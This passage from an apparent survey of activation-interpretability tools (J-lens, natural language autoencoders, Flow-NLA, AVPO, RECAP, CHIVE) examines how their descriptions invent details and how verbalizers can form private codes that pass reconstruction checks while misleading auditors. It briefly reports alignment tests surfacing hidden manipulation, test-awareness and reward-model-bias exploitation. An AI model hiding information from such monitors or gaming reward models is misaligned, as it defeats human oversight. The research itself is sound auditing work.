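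Anthropic also has a newer tool for reading activations that doesn't need a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the model's final-layer activations, at the same position and at every later one. They average this over a thousand prompts:

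$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The result is a single matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates the activation's effect on the last layer, and the model's usual scoring step turns that estimate into a ranked list of tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the scoring step directly to reasoning vectors, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. The matrix corrects for differences between layers. Averaging over many prompts also helps to separate the tokens an activation generally disposes the model to produce from those the model is about to produce in one context.

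In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the words in the lens included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The J-lens has also helped with the kinds of problem NLAs were built for. In alignment tests, it showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when nothing like them appeared in the model's output. It also sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model could show previously hidden malicious tendencies. This is better evidence than the NLA study's because it connects the representation to the model's behavior in the test. It still doesn't settle Šekrst and Geld's question, since a model can treat a scenario as fictional without concluding that someone is testing it.

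For a model trained to please biased reward models, the J-lens produced "reward" and "bias". An NLA might describe the same behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias, which is much more informative if true. A person who sees only the two words has to work out how they are connected, and could invent a connection as easily as a translator could. But the J-lens can't add details from a verbalizer's memory, such as an Oxford paper or a white jacket. It also takes far less compute to use. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix for one layer would have about 17 million numbers, whereas an NLA needs a retrained copy of the model to write each description.

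The basic J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next word. Most of what a model represents also lies outside the concepts the lens is designed to find, so an empty reading is no more reassuring than an NLA description that mentions nothing suspicious.

A set of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication, on an open model, of some of the J-lens findings. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They grouped similar activations, calculated a matrix for each group and learned how much weight to give each one, because some positions in the text had been adding noise to the average. The weights mostly discard groups that produce poor readings.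 The combined result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

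## How often translations invent details, and what reduces it

NLA descriptions often contain false details like the white jacket. To estimate how often this happens and test ways to reduce it, researchers have used the descriptions' claims about the text that the target model read, because anyone can check those claims.

### Themes hold up better than names

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary prose and found that its claims about themes were true more often than its claims about specific details. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims in each description and judged how specific each one was and whether the text supported it. For a passage about Korean historical records, a claim that the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty is about its theme, while a claim that it mentions a man named Jungjong is more specific. Some claims quote words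 that the text supposedly contains.

Most of the false claims were still related to the subject of the text. In the Korean example, the NLA's description referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage never mentioned.

Repetition is another sign that a claim may be true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition works well against random errors, since a verbalizer that picked a king's name at random from a list of 20 would pick the same name at two given tokens only one time in twenty. It is less helpful against consistent errors. If the verbalizer named the most famous Joseon king whenever a text was about the dynasty, the same mistake would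 appear at every token.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual texts were too noisy to check a single claim, but the overall pattern suggests that one reason false details survive training is that they can still help the reconstructor. Even the wrong title, for example, points it to Joseon records.

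These tests cover only claims about the text. Claims about the model's thinking can't be checked against a known answer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the same rules of thumb to them, giving more weight to themes and repeated claims. That is a reasonable guess, but a verbalizer could be much more accurate on one kind of claim than the other.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

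Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at "a substantial rate", and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reads their results as showing that most claims are implausible. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the rate for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used one language model as three separate judges, and limited what each could see:

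- The utility judge sees the description and a multiple-choice question, but not the text. Its questions cover properties of the text such as topic, sentiment and tense, which of ten continuations is the real one, and whether the target went on to answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- The source-support judge sees the description and the text. It splits the description into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skips predictions about what comes next and claims about hidden computation.
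- The writing judge sees only the description, and counts defects such as garbled sentences, contradictions and needless repetition.

In one example, the text gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the person's "actual full name" first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge flags both names as invented, and the writing judge flags them as contradictory. A reader would still learn from the description that the passage is about somebody's real name.

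Across the four NLAs, 76 to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the text. Using the same descriptions, the utility judge answered 79 to 86% of the classification questions correctly and chose the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

Both results are possible because a wrong detail can still reveal something true about the text. Suppose the text is "Alice flew home to Lisbon for her mother's birthday", and the description calls it a family visit in which Maria flies to Porto for a wedding. The family visit is right, but the name, city and occasion are wrong, so three of the four claims are false. A reader of the description could still answer correctly that the text is about travel and family, names a person and mentions a flight.

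Lek and colleagues tested whether descriptions convey anything beyond such general clues. They paired similar texts that give different answers to the same question. An example would be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" With no description, the utility judge was at chance between the two answers. With the right description, late in training, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.7 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry some specific information. However, the paper's headline figure for this test compares the right description with the one for the paired text, and most of the difference comes from the wrong description misleading the judge.

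Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, tested more directly whether readers can tell true details from false ones. A judge read an NLA description and ranked several short accounts of what had happened in a conversation, of which one was true. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge ranked the true one higher in about 86% of comparisons. The task was much harder when the false accounts changed only one or two claims. For the NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, the judge's score was 0.615, against 0.563 when it read a description from an unrelated conversation. The description therefore closed only a small part of the gap to a perfect score:

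$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was about 25%. A judge reading the transcript closed 92 to 100% of the gap, but this comparison favors the transcript because another judge had already used the transcript to filter the false accounts. Denamganaï also quotes a separate evaluation, which found that nearly every NLA description contains a claim that the surrounding context contradicts.

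The verbalizer may invent specifics because it has learned to write them even when its input lacks them. In the warm start, it imitates Claude, which could read the text and was told to be specific and precise. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that a linear probe recovered specific facts from activations only about a third as accurately as the gist, and concluded that many of the facts aren't in the activations.

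### Does further training make it worse?

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, since deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models with the same method, the rate went up. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, and its correlation with reconstruction quality during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss model.

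These correlations are less striking than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Half of the index also measures bad writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw increase too. The disagreement is over the share of unsupported claims, which rose by at most about 11 percentage points in the new runs. Differences in the target models, the texts or the judges could account for a gap of that size. Lek and colleagues cite *How robust are natural language autoencoders* as finding that claims become less plausible during normal training, which gives their result some support.

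Most of the problem is already present after the warm start. The retrained NLAs ended with 78 to 84% of their claims unsupported or contradicted, so if later training added no more than 11 points, the share was already roughly two-thirds or more.

### A true hint that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues think that part of the trouble is the reconstruction score itself. An NLA's reconstructor has to commit to a single vector $u$, and both $u$ and the real activation $H$ have length one. The squared distance between them is therefore $2 - 2\,H \cdot u$. A description usually fits many activations, and if $\mu$ is their average, the expected loss is

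$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H - u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$$

The loss is lowest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu$, where it equals $2 - 2\|\mu\|$. The lowest achievable loss therefore depends only on the length of $\mu$, the average of the activations that fit the description.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no description, the average is zero and the best possible loss is 2. A correct description of "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the best possible loss is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for this description, even though it is true and useful.

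The hint "right or up" also rules out half of the possibilities, but it can earn a large reward. The remaining possibilities have an average of (0.5, 0.5), whose length is about 0.71, so the best loss falls to about 0.59. Training would strongly favour this hint over "horizontal", although both convey the same amount of information.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions and will rarely cancel out so neatly, but the score still depends only on the average. This explains how training can fail to reward some true statements, but not why a verbalizer would make up a name, since giving no credit for those statements doesn't necessarily favour false ones.

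### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task so that a hint like "horizontal" would count. In their method, Flow-NLA, the verbalizer describes the activation as before, but the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to work out what the noise was. The noisy copy is

$$x = a h + b\epsilon, \quad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $h$ is the activation (after a fixed rescaling), $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set the mixture.

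Suppose the real activation is (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, divided by $a$, is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, right has about a 51% chance and up about 44%, so the best guess is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which raises the chance of right to over 95% and moves the best guess to about (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.008, so the description now earns a reward.

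The amount of noise matters. With almost no noise, the copy gives the answer away and the description adds nothing. With almost pure noise, the task turns back into ordinary reconstruction. Lek and colleagues therefore add up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2 \, d\lambda, \quad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

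Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every description, $R$ is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. In the example, "horizontal" raises the ideal reward by about $\log 2$, which is the right amount for a word that halves the possibilities.

The table shows Lek and colleagues' results for the released NLAs, their own reruns of the standard method, and Flow-NLA.

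| Target model | Method | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Standard rerun | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Standard rerun | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
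| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard rerun | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Compared with the reruns, Flow-NLA lowered the share of failed claims by 9 to 17 points with almost no change in classification accuracy. Its descriptions predicted Gemma's responses to a user slightly better, but predicted those of the other two models slightly worse. Lek and colleagues warn that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

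Flow-NLA mostly prevents the increase in invented details that came with standard training, keeping the rate near or below its level after the warm start. Even for Gemma, three in five claims still fail. The new reward does not directly depend on whether statements are true, so a false but informative name can still be rewarded. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly, which helped in a short final phase but made descriptions vague when used throughout training.

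A lower rate of unsupported claims isn't always better for an auditor. The references to a Russian-speaking user helped researchers find Opus 4.6's faulty training data, but a judge comparing them with the English message might well have marked them as invented. Lek and colleagues exclude explicit claims about hidden computation, but references like these look like ordinary claims about the text.

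### Recovering the text before answering

An activation oracle reads an activation and answers a question in a single step, so when the answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the oracle misread the activation or reasoned badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces a method called AVPO that separates reading the activation from reasoning about it. A model called the inverter receives the activation from the last token of a short text and tries to reconstruct the text without seeing the question. A second, frozen model then answers the question from the recovered text alone. If it answers "Portugal" and the recovered text mentions only Lisbon, an auditor can see that the second model supplied the country.

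The inverter first learns to reproduce the original texts word for word. This treats every word as equally important, so the inverter then writes eight versions of each text, and each version is scored. Seventy percent of the score depends on whether another model can use the version to answer questions about the original's gist and details. The other 30% measures how well the names and numbers match. If the original contains "Alice" and "Lisbon" and the version contains "Alice" and "Porto", half the names on each side match, so the match score is 0.5. Further training makes the inverter more likely to write the best version and less likely to write the worst.

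This second stage raised the overall score from 0.389 to 0.624 when Qwen3-4B read activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An activation oracle scored 0.423 and LatentQA's method scored 0.475. Across the main tests, AVPO beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 points on gist and 9.3 on details. It worked even with a different, smaller model as the reader, which suggests that Li and colleagues' failure to get Ministral to read Llama's activations was mostly due to training.

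The gains come partly from the scoring, because the model that judged the main tests had also provided the rewards. The recovered texts also became more repetitive. In the same Qwen3-4B runs, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

A harder test used texts unlike those in training: one-sentence summaries of fictional patients. The table compares the inverter, before and after the second stage, with three earlier methods that answer directly from the activation, including an activation oracle and the one from LatentQA. The last column gives the scores for answering without any information about the patient.

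| | Inverter, first stage only | AVPO | Earlier methods | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0% | 3% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Invented name | 6% | 10% | 87–99% | 0% |
| Age correct within two years | 49% | 27% | 32–39% | 20% |
| Correct sex | 96% | 70% | 99–100% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, mainly because it rarely gave one. When it did, the name was right roughly a quarter of the time, compared with less than a tenth for the earlier methods. The rate of invention was already low before the second stage, so this seems to come from recovering the text first, which allows the second model to indicate that no name was mentioned. The second stage made other answers worse. AVPO was no better at giving the patient's sex than a model with no information, probably because the questions used for its rewards seldom covered such details.

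AVPO may also lose the information that auditors want most. Its training rewards only what matches the original text, so it doesn't encourage reporting a suspicion or plan that the target never wrote down. In Taboo, for example, even a perfectly recovered prompt wouldn't reveal the secret word, which activation oracles could sometimes name. The AVPO paper didn't test the method on hidden secrets, so its advantage over oracles has been shown only for information already readable in the transcript.

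## False descriptions that pass the reconstruction test

Lek and colleagues showed that an NLA can get no reward for a true statement. A more serious problem for an auditor is that an NLA can get as much reward for a false statement as for a true one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test makes this unavoidable, because a description passes if it contains enough information to pick out an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

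### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that makes two claims, that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activations. If so, deleting the second wouldn't change the score. Replacing the second with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words happened to move the rebuilt vector.

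They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have failed, because if the feature had only stood for large southern cities, swapping it probably wouldn't have produced the capital of California.

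Šekrst and Geld admit that this standard isn't perfect either. The features came from a replacement model that researchers trained to imitate Haiku, and may not match anything in Haiku itself. But Haiku gave the answer, so a wrong account of its workings would tend to predict changes that don't happen. The method also takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, so a less laborious one is attractive.

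The reconstruction score depends little on what an activation does. Suppose two models are identical up to the layer that an NLA reads, but different after it. They produce the same activations from the same text, so a given reconstructor will give any description the same score for both. Yet the same activation could lead one model to soften bad news and the other to refuse to answer. The problem is less severe in real models, because training shapes early and late layers together, and an activation often contains some information about how later layers will use it.

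### Should false text cost accuracy?

The best reply is that false text should usually make reconstruction worse, so training should remove it. Some evidence supports this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, the rebuilt vector changed enough to alter Opus 4.6's answers, so words about a state's role can affect reconstruction. Deleting true claims also harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones.

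Šekrst and Geld answer that the score depends on where a word moves the vector, so a false word would score as well as a true one that moved it to the same place. The deletion experiment also covered only claims about the input text. If the score penalised falsehood itself, related and unrelated false claims should do equally badly, but the related ones helped the reconstructor more.

The score therefore doesn't measure truth directly. It could still be a good rough guide if false descriptions nearly always led to poor reconstructions, but we need experiments to find out whether they do.

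### An NLA that started with false statements

Denamganaï points to a direct test by Zhang and Turner. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, on 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. They gave one NLA the usual warm start on Claude's guesses. For another, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

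The researchers tested the NLAs by having them describe activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text. It gave partial credit generously, scored nonsense as 0 and skipped claims it couldn't check. The researchers call this measure plausibility because nobody knows what Qwen was really computing, but it reflects whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim sounds convincing.

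| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's statements, before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up with 99.3% of its claims implausible, which lowered its FVE by only 0.02. Training moved its claims slightly towards the truth, but moved the ordinary NLA's claims much further away from it. The ordinary NLA's final figure is close to the share of supported claims that Lek and colleagues found for Anthropic's own NLA for the same model.

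The descriptions were more closely related to the text than one might expect from the 99.3% figure. For example, one text about exercise equipment broke off mid-word at "exer". The ordinary NLA described it as marketing for exercise and rehabilitation equipment, while the NLA with the false warm start described it as a book on the same subject. Both quoted the last fragment correctly. Claude had almost always quoted the end of the text accurately in the warm-start descriptions, even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods, so the NLA still learned to include this very useful true detail.

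That may explain much of the result. Earlier research found that the last paragraph of an NLA description, which covers the final token, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67. So the rest of a description could be mostly wrong without affecting the score much.

The false statements may also have been informative because they varied with the text. If Claude tends to mention Portuguese fishing villages when the subject is textiles, a reconstructor can learn to associate those villages with textiles. It could then infer the subject correctly from a description that would mislead a person. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

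Training was good at removing text that didn't vary. In one version, each of Claude's guesses ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, an echo of the Roman senator Cato. The NLA had dropped the sentence completely within 100 of about 780 training steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its metaphors, which is harder to cut out. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, only two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

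These NLAs could write only 150 tokens per description, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping to tell activations apart. Training will therefore probably remove a constant bias in the warm start. An error that depends on the text may survive because it helps to identify the activation, and the errors that matter in audits are likely to be of this kind. For example, if Claude guessed that a model was suspicious whenever a prompt looked artificial, the guess would help to identify artificial prompts, so training would put little pressure on the NLA to drop it.

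In response to a reader's question, the researchers tried using the last 64 tokens of each text for the warm start. The finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, but its descriptions imitated the text. For a passage by Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote an old-fashioned lecture on friendship and prudence, which matched the passage's tone but not its subject. The researchers aren't very confident in this quick experiment, but it suggests that quite different kinds of writing can get nearly the same score.

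It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were true of the text 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. It was far more accurate than either NLA for Qwen, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A developer comparing them by FVE alone would have chosen the Qwen NLA whose claims were wrong 99.3% of the time.

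### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto used a more precise method to find out which claims the reconstruction depends on. A language model changes a single claim in a description to a false alternative, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from both versions. The score is the cosine between the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ and the real one $h$, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

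$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Here $c_0$ is the average cosine between mismatched vectors. If changing a claim lowers $\tilde{r}$ by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it.

Suppose a description of the sentence about Alice scores 0.84. Changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" lowers the score to 0.83, and changing "family visit" to "business trip" lowers it to 0.74. With a threshold of 0.05, only the family visit is grounded, even though "Lisbon" is true.

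Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10, so it stayed low at all three thresholds.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound, because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar test detected a topic that was known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If changing claims misses as much as that, the real share would be about

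$$\frac{2.1\%}{0.28} = 7.5\%$$

which is only a rough correction, since the control worked differently. Repetition within a description could hide more. If a description mentions Korea, the Joseon dynasty and royal annals, changing any one of them leaves the other two to point to the right activation.

The quality of the edits also matters. One of the two models Dingeto tried for this job changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68.4% of its edits. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

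If specific claims contribute so little, the score must come mostly from the general meaning, and other edits support this. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score and masking words like "the" and "of" preserved 85%, but masking the content words preserved only 4%.

The 2% figure means that a good score is almost no evidence for any particular detail. It doesn't estimate how many claims are true, because a claim can be true without being grounded. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences, and the share of grounded claims didn't improve.

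Šekrst and Geld propose a similar edit as the first step in checking statements about what a state does. If editing such a statement doesn't change the reconstruction, the auditor should mark the statement as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructed vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the statement predicts. They also want NLA reports to list these statements separately from the ones that only identify the activation. By Dingeto's figures, nearly all specific claims about the input text would fail at the first step. Passing both steps wouldn't prove a statement true, since a made-up description could also steer the model.

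### False words that the reconstructor relies on

It is hard to know exactly what an activation contains on real text, so Dingeto trained small models from scratch on 120,000 stories generated from a template. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending, all chosen at random from short lists. The NLA reads an activation from a point between the object and the activity, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

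In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA described her as being at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. This description scored 0.94 on the reconstruction test.

| Claim | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

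The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. Dingeto calls the false claims private codes. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned to use "market", "mirror" and "paint" to pass on information that the words don't express. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the activity hadn't yet been chosen in the text, so no statement about it could have described the activation. Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

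An independent reconstructor can expose false descriptions that pass the reconstruction test. Dingeto trained one without showing it any descriptions by the NLA under test, so it couldn't learn the patterns in them. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of the claims in the coded positions were grounded, compared with 8 to 23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to the independent reconstructor being worse. The results were much the same when Dingeto trained it on differently worded sentences.

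Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule such codes out. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "Lisbon" and "Oslo" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the rule to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

$$AR\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(AV(h)))\big) = AR(AV(h))$$

If the model that writes the descriptions swaps the words "Lisbon" and "Oslo", and the model that reconstructs activations from them swaps the words back, every activation is reconstructed exactly as before and the score stays the same. But a person would read "Oslo" in descriptions of Lisbon, so even a perfect score can't show that the words have their ordinary meanings.

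The proof covers only the score, not the rest of NLA training, where the warm start and the penalty for departing from it make a wholesale swap unlikely. Denamganaï also notes that reconstruction and usefulness to readers could still go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

### Why Anthropic found little sign of codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewording descriptions. Rewording keeps the meaning, so this test wouldn't expose a code like "mirror", which depends on what the description says. Dingeto also found no reliance on exact wording in a paraphrase test on the released NLA.

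The stories may also encourage private codes more than ordinary text does. They all have the same gist, so an NLA can only tell them apart by their details, and every detail comes from a list of 8 to 20 words. With web text, an NLA can get most of its score from the subject and style. Dingeto doesn't report private codes in the released NLA, whose main fault was stating details that didn't matter.

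Denamganaï tested whether descriptions from two released NLAs depend on private conventions. A reconstructor turned both a description and a proposed account of the conversation into vectors, and Denamganaï measured how similar the vectors were. Because both vectors come from text, a reconstructor made for a different model can also be used. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the NLA's own. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better on some comparisons, which suggests that this NLA's descriptions depend partly on private conventions.

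There is good evidence that codes can form, and some evidence of a mild version in one released NLA. Nobody has shown that they are common in NLAs for large models, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they would probably develop with enough training. An independent reconstructor would be a better safeguard than paraphrasing, but it would add to the resources needed for an already resource-intensive method.

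### Training the target model to be readable

Changing the verbalizer can't help if the facts aren't in the activation. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target model, with a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). While the target trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen content from one of its layers, and their errors count towards the target's own loss:

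$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much readability matters compared with predicting text. The model and the predictors could develop an encoding that only those predictors can read, so Dingeto measures success with new probes not used in training.

A simpler idea is to train the target model so that its activations match their reconstructions. Dingeto tried this and found that it erased information, because the easiest way to make an activation match an incomplete reconstruction is to remove whatever the reconstruction left out.

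On the story models, RECAP worked almost perfectly. All of the chosen content could be recovered with new probes, and the descriptions from new NLAs were correct nearly every time, with no codes in any of the five runs. For Mia's story, the new description correctly included the forest and the compass. RECAP raised the model's loss by 0.001 nats per token, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

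Success was only partial on Pythia-160M, a small open language model that had already been trained on ordinary text. Dingeto trained it further to keep track of which of 64 common words had appeared recently:

- New probes distinguished present from absent words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, where guessing would score 0.5.
- The cost was 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability for the correct token, and was too small to distinguish from zero.
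- When a new NLA said that one of these words had appeared, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% or less without RECAP.

The NLA was therefore still wrong more often than not, and false claims that the reconstructor relied on became less common but didn't disappear. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true statements didn't fix this. A probe that found words at the same rate was right about 80% of the time. For content chosen in advance, it makes more sense to check the NLA with the probe than to trust the NLA's text. In an adversarial test, false claims could get past the reconstruction score, but probes on RECAP-trained models still caught most of them.

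Keeping track of 512 words increased the loss much more, by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which means the model gave the correct token 13 to 18% less probability. Most of the benefit was gone after 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them on every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers would have to keep using RECAP through every later stage of training, and they can't add it to a finished model without retraining it.

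RECAP's most important limit is that it needs correct answers to train on. Dingeto could check whether a word had appeared by looking at the text, but no such record exists for an unspoken suspicion or a hidden motive. The readable content also may not affect the model's behaviour, since Pythia's barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations that held that content.

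## Whether translations predict behaviour better than the transcript does

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by using it to predict what would have changed that behaviour. If a model gave reckless medical advice because the user claimed to be a doctor, deleting the claim should change the advice. An explanation that fits the transcript but gets the cause wrong will lead to wrong predictions about such edits. Auditors need these tests because rebuilding an activation doesn't show why a model acted as it did.

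Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to test translators. Earlier tests mostly planted a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, so the researchers knew the possible cause in advance. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and finds its causes by experiment.

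### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

CHIVE has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
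3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the best-supported investigations.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns

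$$\lfloor \text{random} \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where "random" is a number from 0 up to 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed that it was between 2 and 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, often after working through each step correctly.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
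|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |

Within the script, the error therefore depends only on the pair of names, which suggest that the result lies between "min" and "max".

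The researchers treat only the measured results as ground truth, not the agent's written explanations. From each investigation, they derived up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had chosen to try those edits. After filtering out vague or unreliable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

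### Predictions with and without a translator

Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE with labelled features. Opus couldn't edit the prompt or steer the target, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

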